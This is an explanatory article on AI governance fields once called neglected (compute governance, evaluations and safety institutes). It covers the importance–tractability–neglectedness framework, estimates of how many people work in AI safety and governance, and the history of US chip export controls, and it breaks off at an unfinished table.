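# AI governance fields once called neglected that later filled: compute governance, model evaluations and government safety institutes

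## What it means to call a field neglected

AI governance shapes how companies, states and individuals develop and use artificial intelligence, through law, technical standards, company policy or international agreement. Part of it deals with catastrophic risks from AI systems that pursue goals at odds with those of their makers, from people who use capable systems to do large-scale harm, and from upheavals that arrive faster than institutions can adapt. Around 2020 very few people did this work, but three of its fields have since drawn researchers, funders and governments. Compute governance uses AI chips and data centres to monitor, allocate or restrict AI development. Model evaluations test what AI models can do or tend to do, and chiefly test frontier models (the most capable of their time) for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Government safety institutes are state bodies that test advanced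 AI models and advise governments on them.

Lennart Heim came to compute governance as a hardware engineer. He had noticed that computing power was an important input to AI progress, but when he looked for people who had thought about the implications, he found little beyond an OpenAI blog post with a steeply rising curve. In an interview published as *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he recalled his first conclusion: "I guess I must be wrong if nobody's working on this." He assumed that smart people already had the matter in hand. When he asked around about why nobody was working on it, he was invited to do it himself.

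Heim was only partly right that the field was empty. He later learned that others had looked into compute before him without finishing any project. Some got stuck, and others went into government, where they worked on the subject but stopped communicating with the outside world. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, pointed out that dozens of people at most were then concerned with longer-term AI governance, so it was unsurprising that none of them had both a background in compute and the energy to start a research agenda. He also guessed that many officials had been thinking about chips, since the American restrictions on chip exports to China probably took years to prepare. The claim that "nobody is working on this" was therefore close to true of published research by people who shared Heim's concerns, but probably false of governments.

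### The framework and its arithmetic

Headcounts matter so much in these discussions because effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, compares problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. The EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the movement's main discussion site, traces this method to Holden Karnofsky's work around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project to find promising causes for large donors. (The project later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving.) Karnofsky's *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (2013) described short investigations, some of about 20 hours, into how significant a problem was, what anyone could do about it and who else was working on it. He wanted causes with "room for more philanthropy", meaning causes that attracted too little investment relative to others.

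A year later GiveWell's *Narrowing down U.S. policy areas* listed the criteria as importance, tractability and crowdedness, and warned that crowdedness was hard to assess. A policy area may get a lot of attention, or a lot of money from interest groups, but little from philanthropists. It may also have a lot of academic research but hardly any think-tank work.

The mathematics came in December 2014, when Owen Cotton-Barratt published an essay at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on the value of research into problems of unknown difficulty. Suppose that people have already put resources *z* into a problem, and that one more dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by *k*/*z*, where *k* is a constant. The chance that a dollar buys then shrinks in proportion to what others have already spent. If *B* is the benefit of having the solution this year instead of next, the expected value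 of the extra dollar is

*kB*/*z*.

Here *B* corresponds to importance, *k* to tractability and 1/*z* to neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three factors, and he took the match as some evidence that they were sound. He tried a similar formula on nuclear fusion, with guessed inputs: $5 billion of annual spending, $1,000 billion of annual benefit, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reached 100 times the amount spent so far. The result was about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar.

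The version in general use, which the EA Forum entry also credits to him, appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation, the same one that broadcast Heim's interview, and its readers mostly want to know what one more person would add. It breaks that quantity into three ratios:

- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
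- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra person (or dollar)

Multiply them and the middle terms cancel, which leaves good done per extra person.

An invented example shows the cancelling. Suppose each percentage point of a problem solved is worth 10,000 units of good, and a 1% increase in resources solves 0.05% of the problem. If 20 people already work on it, one more person adds 5% to the workforce and solves 0.25% of the problem, which is worth 2,500 units. If 200 people already work on it, one more person adds 0.5% and solves 0.025%, which is worth 250 units.

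| Factor | 20 people at work | 200 people at work |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (good per 1% solved) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tractability (% solved per 1% more resources) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Neglectedness (% more resources per extra person) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Good done by one more person | 2,500 | 250 |

The tenfold drop comes entirely from the third row. It depends on the assumption that the second row stays constant, so that each 1% increase solves the same share of the problem however large the field already is. Economists would call this logarithmic returns, a form of diminishing returns, in which each further person adds less than the one before, usually because earlier people took the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours regards diminishing returns as the norm for whole problem areas, but *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, in its current career guide, says that returns may increase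 while fewer than about a hundred people work on an issue.

The three inputs differ considerably in how well anyone can check them. Cotton-Barratt thought neglectedness a tricky empirical question, importance a trickier and more speculative one, and tractability mostly guesswork. That may help explain why people rely so heavily on headcount in practice, since they can at least try to count who works in a field.

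### Three meanings of the word

In the formula, neglectedness measures the quantity of resources in a field, not whether that quantity is reasonable. 80,000 Hours scores it on a scale that drops two points for each tenfold increase in staff: 12 for one full-time person or fewer, 10 for ten people and 8 for a hundred. It is wary of very high scores because even obscure problems usually attract some group, as Heim's unfinished predecessors illustrate. Unless a thorough search shows otherwise, it assumes that any given problem receives at least $1 million a year.

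People also call a field "neglected" when they mean that it has fewer people than it should. Karnofsky's under-investment was a judgement of this kind, because it compared what a cause received with what its importance and prospects would justify. The two meanings are easy to confuse. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* introduces neglectedness by asking whether a cause already receives "adequate attention and resources", then states a preference for causes that get less attention from others, which is a different test. Its comparison of diseases illustrates the difference. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis and draws roughly a hundred times the annual research money. Tuberculosis research still gets about $800 million a year, a large sum by the standards of AI governance, so it is neglected only relative to the number of deaths from the disease.

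In the remaining use, a field is neglected when few people work on it for the reason the speaker has in mind, even if many work on it for other reasons. Wiblin's officials fit this use. Somebody who drafts chip export rules to preserve a military advantage is working on compute, but may never have thought about AI systems escaping human control. 80,000 Hours separates "direct effort", by groups consciously focused on a problem, from "indirect effort", by groups that contribute to it while pursuing something else. Its example is ageing, where few institutes try to prevent the underlying causes but a great deal of ordinary biomedical research helps. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort when it scores neglectedness, and adjusts for indirect effort under tractability, because doubling the dedicated staff will solve less where outsiders have already tried many of the promising approaches.

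The choice of whom to count can change a field's apparent size several times over. A narrow count includes only people who work on a topic because of catastrophic risk from AI, while a broad count includes everyone who works on it. Both are legitimate, but readers can infer little about how much work is being done from a claim of neglect based on a narrow count. The people left out may be working on the same problem, or on a related one with a shorter time horizon. Wiblin suspected the latter was true of government, because staff in agencies and legislatures rarely have time to think five or ten years ahead, so a topic can have many people working on its near-term problems and almost nobody on its long-term ones.

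### Wiebe's objection

Michael Wiebe, who has proposed a revised version of the framework, would drop the word "neglected" because in everyday speech it means improperly overlooked. A field may be empty because people have overlooked it, or because it is intractable, in which case it does not deserve more attention. Calling the field neglected rules out the second explanation without examining it, since a neglected field deserves more attention by definition. The advice to work on neglected problems then adds very little, because people already know to favour problems that others have wrongly ignored. Wiebe would instead use "crowdedness", meaning the number of people or amount of money already going to a problem, and would argue separately about how much the problem matters and how tractable it is.

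The objection applies to the second use above, "fewer than there should be", but not to plain counts. Someone can say "ten people work on this" without assuming anything about whether an eleventh should. 80,000 Hours partly concedes the point. It heads its scoring table "Crowdedness Score" and says that neglectedness is a good proxy only when other people stay away for bad reasons. Ageing is an awkward case by that standard, because one reason so few institutes work on its causes is that many scientists think the problem is very hard.

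Heim at first made the opposite mistake to the one Wiebe describes. He took an empty field as a sign that there was nothing in it, whereas an advocate takes it as a sign of opportunity. Counting the people in a field can't show which reading is right. In Heim's case, the whole community was tiny and hardly anyone in it knew hardware, which explained the gap and favoured the advocate's reading. But the evidence was mixed, since some of those who had tried before him did get stuck.

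### Why a neglect claim carries a date

To call a problem neglected is to claim that too few people or too little money go to it, and the claim holds, at best, for the time when it is made. In the invented example above, one more person would do 2,500 units of good in a field of 20 people. Once the field has grown to 200, that figure is ten times too high, even if the problem's importance and difficulty haven't changed.

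It was once accurate to call childhood vaccination neglected, but it no longer is. According to 80,000 Hours, vaccination lacked funding in the 1990s. One estimate put the cost of saving a life by expanding coverage in sub-Saharan Africa during the 2000s at about $300 in 2025 dollars, while the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life. Organisations such as Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, have since taken most of the funding opportunities in vaccination, leaving no obvious ones for individual donors.

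Calling a field neglected can make it less so, because people usually make the claim to recruit. In his 2023 interview, Heim urged chip designers, software engineers and cryptographers to try governance work, and each one who did made the field slightly less neglected. Funders can have the same effect faster. Coefficient Giving judged lead poisoning neglected when it received $10–15 million a year in philanthropic money. It launched a fund in 2024 and put in $42 million in the fund's first year, so the figure that had justified the fund was out of date within about a year.

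The people who devised the early formulas knew they left out this feedback. Cotton-Barratt assumed that other people's funding would not respond to one's own, but noted that the error could run in either direction. Work in an area may persuade others that it is worthwhile, or it may lead them to contribute less as the best opportunities are taken. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way of handling problems that will receive much more effort later, and suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are today. How much expected arrivals should lower the value of entering early is a separate calculation. Even after a claim of neglect has drawn enough people to a field to make the claim outdated, others continue to enter because of old articles and talks that repeat it.

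When a field fills, it may stop being neglected in only one sense of the word. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, Heim (2025) addressed a Washington conference on technical AI policy, a wider subject than compute. He recalled that the subject had been a niche when he started four or five years earlier. He guessed that his audience numbered 200 or 300, but said there were "still not plenty enough" people for the challenge he expected. It was plainly no longer true that nobody worked on the subject. He could still claim a shortage because that claim depended on how large he thought the task was, which a headcount could not settle.

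## How many people work on AI governance, and how they are counted

Nobody keeps a register of people who work on AI governance, so every published figure is an estimate. In late 2022, the best available estimates put the number who did this work because of catastrophic risk at about 100. By September 2025, one of the estimators had raised his figure to about 500. Both figures are in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people who each work half-time on the subject count as one. A rise from 100 to 500 in three years is growth of 71% a year. Some of that growth is real, but some comes from a change in whom he counted.

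### About a hundred people in 2022

In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2023) estimated that around 400 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. About three quarters did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance and advocacy.

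Hilton's count was narrow. He left out people who were still training for the work, engineers who built systems that safety researchers might use, and anyone who helped only indirectly, for instance by trying to prevent wars between great powers. For the people he included, he counted only the time they spent on existential risks, so a lawyer who spent one day a week on such risks and four on facial recognition would add 0.2 FTE.

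He then made the estimate in three ways. First, he took AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, and judged how many of each organisation's listed staff worked directly on the risk. Second, he adapted a model by Gavin Leech that is meant to include academics. Third, he used a list of organisations that Stephen McAleese had drawn up a few months earlier, slightly changing McAleese's categorisation.

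| Starting point | Technical FTE (mean) | Governance FTE (mean) | Governance, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 | 151 | 51–359 |
| Leech's model | 580 | 100 | 48–268 |
| McAleese's list | 267 | 81 | 36–193 |
| Geometric mean of the three | 312 | 107 | |

To get a geometric mean of three numbers, one multiplies them and takes the cube root. For governance that is

(151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3) ≈ 107.

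This kind of average suits guesses that may be wrong by some multiple, because a single high figure raises it less. It made little difference for governance, where an ordinary average gives 111, but it lowered the technical figure from 348 to 312. The two estimates total 419, which Hilton presented as "around 400", with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. He also estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, such as support staff, but his interval ran from 2 to 2,357.

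Leech's model is the only one of the three that reaches far beyond organisations known for safety work. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, started from between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and asked what share of their work bears on the long-term problem. Let *C* be the share of AI research that aims at making systems more capable and *S* the share that aims at short-term safety. Let *CS* be the part of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and *SL* the part of short-term safety that also helps with long-term safety. The relevant share is then

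(*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*).

With invented values of 90% for *C*, 2% for *S*, 5% for *CS* and 10% for *SL*, the relevant share is 0.65%, or 585 of 90,000 researchers. Since *SL* appears in both terms, raising it to 20% doubles the answer, and nobody has a good way to measure *SL*. Leech treated this academic work as 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, and warned readers not to trust the model's average outputs. Several commenters thought the discount should be larger, because people rarely solve the hardest parts of a problem while trying to do something else. One pointed out that many academics study animals, but nobody would call animal welfare crowded for that reason.

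The estimates in the table were not fully independent. McAleese's figure for non-technical work in 2022 was 100, close to Hilton's 107, but Hilton had used McAleese's list as an input. All three methods also relied on Hilton's judgement of who belonged in the field.

McAleese rounded his figure from an estimate of 86 non-technical people, with a range of 41 to 203. For *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022), he listed organisations and estimated how many people at each worked full-time on existential risk from AI. His non-technical category covered governance, policy and "meta-level" work such as the post itself. An early version had a total of 93. A commenter argued for about 55, mainly because McAleese had counted whole teams at places such as Georgetown's Centre for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where only a few researchers focused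 on safety. McAleese cut several entries, kept CSET at 10, and added some people he had missed elsewhere.

Hilton spent only about two days on his estimate and didn't think more work would be worthwhile. An earlier version, which took three or four hours, had given a total of 300 people. He attributed the increase to 400 to better counting, not growth, and the governance part stayed at about 100, which was a third of the earlier total and a quarter of the later one. On 80,000 Hours' scoring scale, going from 300 to 400 people lowers a problem's score by only a quarter of a point, which helps explain why he didn't pursue a more precise count. But a reader pointed out that the estimate didn't indicate whether Hilton wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese replied in 2025 that a few thousand seemed the minimum, based on the staff of large projects such as the Human Genome Project.

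### From 100 to 500

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that 600 people worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical AI safety, or 1,100 in all. Since McAleese's first count in 2022, the technical group had doubled and the non-technical group had grown fivefold, from a quarter of the total to almost half.

For each organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess. The guesses for large companies are especially rough. Commenters thought his estimate of 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind was too low, and he agreed that he might be underestimating both that company and Anthropic because he counted only teams that worked on safety full-time. Readers also noticed that he had entered one organisation twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

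To support his headcount, McAleese cited Google Scholar, where researchers choose the subject tags on their own profiles. He found 45 people with the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. The number grew by at least 88% a year, faster than his headcount. The tag is a weak check on the headcount, though, because anyone studying the subject can adopt it, for whatever reason they study it. In 2022 about 37 of the 45 worked at organisations already on his list, so the tag and the narrow count then covered much the same people. He gave no such comparison for the 300, many of whom may study discrimination, copyright or public procurement.

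### How much of the rise is growth

McAleese reported that the non-technical field was growing by about 30% a year. At that rate, 100 people would have become about 220 by 2025, not 500. The two claims conflict because they are based on different estimates of the field's size in earlier years.

McAleese's 30% growth rate comes from a curve he fitted to the years 2010 to 2025. He didn't have a headcount for each organisation in each year, so he assumed that every organisation had been its present size since it was founded. His estimate therefore includes ten governance staff at DeepMind in 2010, the year it began, and 40 people at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) from 2018 onwards, although he had counted 10 there in 2022. On this assumption, his 2025 list gives a total of 294 people in 2022, more than three times what he had found at the time, and growth since then of only 18%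 a year.

It isn't entirely clear how he got 30%. He found that a straight line fitted the non-technical data well, but a straight line adds the same number of people each year, so it has no constant percentage growth rate. The 30% is probably the average annual growth from DeepMind's ten people in 2010 to the 489 on his itemised list in 2025. We can learn very little from that average about the three years in which most people believe the field took off.

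The curve has misled at least one reader into concluding that governance was growing more slowly than technical safety even in the most recent three years. McAleese's two headcounts suggest that governance was growing faster.

A better test is to compare the two lists organisation by organisation. The 2025 table itemises 489 of the 500 people.

| Where the non-technical staff worked | 2022 list | 2025 list |
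|---|---|---|
| Twelve organisations on both lists | 76 | 166 |
| Organisations founded by 2022 but absent from that year's list | not counted | 128 |
| Organisations dated 2023 or later | none | 195 |
| People outside the listed organisations | 10 | not counted |
| Total | 86 | 489 |

The twelve organisations on both lists grew by about 30% a year, and GovAI accounted for a third of the increase. The 195 people at newer bodies are mostly real growth too, although some presumably moved from older organisations. One of these bodies, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an old research institute that McAleese dated to 2024 as an advocacy group. Of the 195 people, 85 work for government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union.

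The other 128 people make growth harder to estimate, because they work at organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society, which all had staff in 2022 whom McAleese didn't count. If these organisations were already their present size in 2022, the total that year was 214, and the field has since grown by about 32% a year. If they grew at the same pace as the twelve, they had about 59 people in 2022, which makes the total about 145 and growth since then about 50% a year. The second assumption seems more realistic, and it implies that the field more than tripled in three years, which is very fast but well short of a fivefold rise.

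Even that figure may be too high, because the definition also loosened within organisations that appear on both lists. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, went from 4 people to 25. A commenter who works there guessed that perhaps a quarter of the 25, or about 6, did work relevant to the most advanced AI. McAleese replied that he had tried to guess the relevant fraction at each organisation, may have guessed too high for some, and could lower this one. Counting 6 people instead of 25 reduces growth at the twelve organisations from 30% to about 25% a year. The 2025 list also has separate categories for advocacy and whistleblower support, whereas the arguments over the 2022 list were mostly about how many researchers each organisation employed.

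### Who is missing from the lists

Other objections suggested that the 2025 count was too low. One commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years kept going up. His 2022 estimate for 2016 was fewer than 50 technical researchers, but his 2025 estimate for the same year was more than 100. The commenter reasoned that if McAleese always discovers people late, he is probably missing many now, and the true number could be 50% to 100% higher. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, which supports the commenter's point, and had also changed his model. In the earlier model each organisation grew steadily from its founding, while in the newer one it starts at full size, which raises past figures even if he finds nobody new.

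The non-technical lists offer a rough check that avoids the second problem. If the 2022 total should have been about 145 instead of 86, the correct figure was about 70% higher than McAleese's, which is within the commenter's range. This doesn't show that the 2025 list is short by as much. AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute work on many harms of AI that have little to do with extinction, so McAleese may have been right to leave them out in 2022 under a narrow definition.

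A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, made the more basic complaint that McAleese had estimated the number of people at AI safety organisations, not the number who work on AI safety. Many academics do such work without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. McAleese had listed 10 people for the center, and the researcher thought 18 was more accurate. McAleese agreed that he was using the first number as a proxy for the second and said he might add a category for the people this missed.

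80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written by Zershaaneh Qureshi in February 2026, also calls 1,100 a likely undercount for this reason and estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks. That is the newest estimate of the whole field, but it has no stated method and no separate figure for governance. If governance has kept the share it had in McAleese's count, a total of 3,000 would include more than 1,300 people working on governance. In an undated reply to a reader, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd was confident that the number of people working on misalignment (AI systems with the wrong goals) was in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of prediction, but that these were still unpublished. No funder seems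 to have published its own headcount.

Some estimates are much smaller. In a March 2026 newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. She based this on a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies, so her figure needn't conflict with Qureshi's, which was published within a month of hers.

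A broad count of people working on AI governance would have to include officials, corporate lawyers and lobbyists. Lobbyists are the easiest to count because American law requires them to disclose what they lobby on. In *Generative Influence*, written for the campaign group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched these disclosures for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and data centres. The number of federal lobbyists who reported such work at least once in a year was flat from 2020 to 2022, then rose 39% a year, from 1,332 in 2022 to 3,570 in 2025, when they made up more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The number of lobbyist-client pairings rose faster, by 54% a year, from 1,672 to 6,110 over the same period.

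The 3,570 lobbyists are a count of people, not full-time equivalents (FTE), and most of them also lobby on other subjects. If each spent a tenth of their time on AI, a fraction made up for illustration, they would amount to 357 FTE, fewer than McAleese's 500. Businesses use the term "AI governance" even more broadly, often to mean how a company manages its own use of AI. According to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, 77% of organisations are working on AI governance in some form.

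Adding lobbyists to the narrow count would also combine people with opposing goals. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbyist–client pairings in 2025, and Public Citizen blames them for the failure of federal regulation. The US Chamber of Commerce alone had 91 lobbyists reporting AI issues, more than twice GovAI's staff on McAleese's list. The number of lobbyists matters to someone deciding whether to work on AI legislation, but she cannot assume they are already doing some of the work she would do.

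## Compute governance: from a handful of researchers to government policy

In mid-2023, perhaps 10 to 20 people worked full-time on compute governance because of existential risk. By then, compute governance was already national policy in the United States, which had barred its companies from selling their best AI chips to China.

### Why governments can control chips

Developers build AI systems from three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Datasets and algorithms are hard to restrict because anyone who obtains them can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Chips are physical objects, and capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies four properties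 that make compute governable: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Large clusters of chips are detectable because they use a lot of space and electricity. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling, networking or storage. In 2023 only about 140 data centres worldwide had capacities of roughly 100 megawatts or more. Satellite images can reveal most buildings of this size, although an owner might hide one underground or inside another industrial site. The images also can't show what the computers inside are doing.

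Excludability means that whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them. Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which can cut off a customer at any time. Compute is quantifiable because anyone can count chips and measure how fast they run, but there is no comparable unit for a research team's talent. In the supply chain, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures around 90% of those chips.

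Since compute is quantifiable, a regulator can convert a limit on training into a number of chips to look for. The total number of operations in a training run is

*C* = *N* × *r* × *u* × *t*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *r* the operations each can perform per second, *u* the fraction of that speed reached in practice, and *t* the time in seconds. Suppose that a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, that it reaches 40% of this, and that training lasts six months, or about 1.6 × 10^7 seconds. A run of 10^26 operations then needs about 16,000 chips, which would draw some 20 megawatts at the rate of the Amazon cluster. Heim had a similar scale in mind in the interview that Wiblin and Harris published. He wanted a registry of everyone with more than about 5,000 chips, and guessed that fewer than 100 organisations in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were then ordering even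 1,000 chips for a couple of months.

The method has two well-known weaknesses. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, according to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI cited by BlueDot Impact. At that rate, a developer could match the 16,000-chip model with 2,000 chips after two years. Some specialised models also need very little compute from the start. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) gave the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and used less than a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4. They concluded that compute governance suits risks from a small number of very large models.

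### The first papers

Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang as among the first to point out, in 2018, that compute mattered for governance. The first sustained work came from CSET, the Georgetown think tank, where Saif Khan wrote or co-wrote a series of papers on chips between December 2019 and 2021. According to CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter*, chips made with the latest technology were at least ten times as cost-effective as older ones, and designs specialised for AI made training a further 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective. A country without such chips would therefore pay 100 to 10,000 times as much for the same work. Only a few factories, with 8.5% of the world's chipmaking capacity, could make them, and firms in the United States and allied countries owned the necessary technology. CSET thought that if those countries jointly kept it from China, China might be unable to make state-of-the-art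 AI chips for at least a decade.

This was an argument about national advantage, but in CSET's longer technical report, *AI Chips* (2020), Khan and Alexander Mann also promised recommendations on how to use that advantage "to ensure beneficial development and adoption of AI technologies".

*Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, June 2021) collected suggestions from people at GovAI for junior researchers. Four of them concerned compute: public funds that would give academics access to it, the responsibilities of cloud and chip companies, China's access to advanced chips, and the influence of the companies that supply compute. Researchers, mostly at CSET, had explored China's access in "by far the greatest detail". Markus Anderljung, who wrote the compute entries, saw merit in keeping the supply chain concentrated, because countries would depend on one another, which might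 deter conflict, and there would be fewer companies to coordinate. But he worried that export controls would tie compute governance too closely to national security and spoil the chances of global cooperation. He also expected American policymakers to find it very hard not to overuse these controls, and thought overuse would push China to build its own industry.

Heim wrote the series *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) during a research programme at Stanford, where one of his two mentors was a CSET researcher. He spent roughly 300 hours on it, partly to find out whether the subject suited him. He drew directly on two other main early contributions, taking his case for governing compute from Anderljung and Carlier and his account of the supply chain from Khan. People he spoke to agreed more about compute than about other parts of AI governance, at least on the broad goal of keeping it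 from less cautious developers. In a footnote, he called it somewhat likely that governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly "within the next decades", and the United States did so about a year later.

### The counts of 2022 and 2023

*AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), a forum post that encouraged engineers to enter governance while the field was still small, put the number of people doing technical work in AI governance at 8 to 15 full-time equivalents. The estimate came from one expert who was involved in the work. It counted only people concerned with especially large-scale risks from AI, but covered a wide range of jobs: designing security features for chips, detecting hidden data centres by their heat, protecting AI models from theft, forecasting AI progress and writing technical standards. A footnote acknowledged that significantly more people did most of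 these kinds of work for other reasons.

The other estimate, from 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware*, is that 10 to 20 FTE were working on compute governance in mid-2023, and another 3 to 12 on forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware. It too counts only people motivated by existential risk, and it excludes support staff. The author asked some people, tallied those they already knew of, and adjusted the upper bound for uncertainty.

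The two estimates can't be used to measure growth because they count different kinds of work. The 2022 figure includes security and standards work that has little to do with chips, but leaves out lawyers and policy analysts who do non-technical work on compute. The 2023 figure includes the analysts and leaves out the standards work. The estimates do establish the order of magnitude: the combined 2023 range of 13 to 32 people is between about an eighth and just under a third of the hundred or so Hilton counted in AI governance as a whole. Both estimates came from people who wanted to recruit and could count only those they or their contacts had heard of. That method misses people like Heim's predecessors, who had gone into government and stopped publishing.

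### Governments arrive

The United States began restricting technology exports to China before most of this research was done. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts that the first Trump administration restricted exports to particular Chinese firms, notably Huawei, and that the Biden administration then expanded the controls dramatically. In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats that speech as the background to the rules that followed.

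The Biden administration announced those rules on 7 October 2022. They prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the equipment and software that China would need to make its own. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called them a "genuine landmark" in US-China relations. The rules went further than the early researchers had advised. According to Anderljung's summary, CSET had suggested controls on chips for the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and partners of the Chinese military, but not for Chinese companies in general.

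The rules also raised the standing of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them. Hardly anyone outside the trade had heard of it before 2022. By 2026, when The Wire China published *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, an interview with the bureau's former head, the bureau had become one of the chief regulators of Nvidia, the world's most valuable company.

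Compute then became a basis for safety regulation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. The order also required reports on any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, the capacity of about 100,000 of the chips in the example above. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

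When Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, no publicly known model had reached the general threshold, although one appeared to exceed the biological one. The European Union's AI Act set a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, which at the time covered three or four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Developers of models above it must give the EU's AI Office the results of safety tests and report serious incidents.

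The report by Sastry and colleagues was the field's attempt to catch up with what governments were already doing. It had nineteen authors, close to the upper estimate for everyone working in compute governance nine months earlier. The comparison is a poor guide to staff numbers because several of the nineteen, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the economist Diane Coyle, were known for other work. Their participation indicates that established academics now thought the subject worth their time. The report described twelve possible mechanisms, including an international registry of AI chips, mandatory reporting by cloud companies, a jointly run international AI project, and chips that would refuse to join large clusters. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable.

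*Computing Power and the Governance of AI* has nineteen authors, five of whom gave OpenAI as an affiliation. In a summary for GovAI, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues called suspicion of bias towards AI developers "healthy" and said that many of the mechanisms discussed had received only cursory investigation.

### Looser rules and stricter bills

The safety part of compute governance proved the easiest to undo in the United States. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, including its 10^26 threshold. In May 2025 his administration also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a late Biden measure that had sorted countries into three tiers with different controls on AI chips. The administration promised a replacement and announced new steps to strengthen export controls.

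The export controls on China survived, but the consensus behind them weakened. As late as March 2025, according to Phenomenal World (2025), no major technology company dared to suggest that China should have access to leading American AI hardware. That year the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the government in *The H20 Problem* to stop shipments of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that officials had told it the exports broke restrictions on supercomputers. By August, however, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was making deals directly with the president, who expected to meet him again about selling China a weakened version of a more powerful chip. A former official who served under both Trump and Biden told The Wire China, in *Walling Off China* (2025), that export controls "aren't in vogue".

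Congress moved the other way. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require makers of advanced AI chips to build in location verification before exporting them. According to Legis1, a site that covers legislation, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, and it had 30 backers, 17 Republicans and 13 Democrats. In January 2026 the same committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to adversaries, much as it can review arms sales. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that the White House's AI adviser criticised the bill and that the national security establishment praised it.

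In July 2026 both bills and a third, the MATCH Act, were due to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. A report reproduced by Senator Banks's office in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) called this "a big win for China hawks". The bills' fate was still undecided in the autumn. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared a text passed by the full House with one that had not gone beyond the Senate Armed Services Committee. In mid-November Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, was still urging Congress to leave such provisions out to avoid harming the American chip industry.

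### Who came, and what they wanted

Most of the government activity had little to do with catastrophic risk as Heim or Anderljung understood it. Sastry and colleagues said that governments targeted compute "mostly" to help their own countries thrive and to prevent misuse by adversaries. BlueDot Impact later reached the same view, and the main measures support it.

| Measure | What it does | Main purpose |
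|---|---|---|
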